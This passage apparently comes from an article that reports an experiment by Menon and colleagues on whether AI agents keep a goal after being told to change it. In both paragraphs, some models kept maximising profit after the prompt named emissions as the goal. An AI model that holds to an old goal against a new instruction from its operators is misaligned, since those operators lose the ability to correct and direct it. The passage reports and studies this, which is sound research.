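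Another experiment by Menon and colleagues bears on whether such goals belong to the model. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original prompt to name emissions as the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting. These models pursued their goal reliably and gave it up when a person changed one instruction, as critics of the compounding-error argument would expect. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit.

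Models that keep pursuing an old goal after a new instruction could be strongly committed to that goal or could simply be copying their earlier trades, since both would produce the same behaviour. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models had overlooked the new instruction or disregarded it. They point out that drift has so far made it harder for an agent to follow a harmful plan over a long period. More stable goals would remove that limit and make it more important that agents accept a change of goal from the people who run them.
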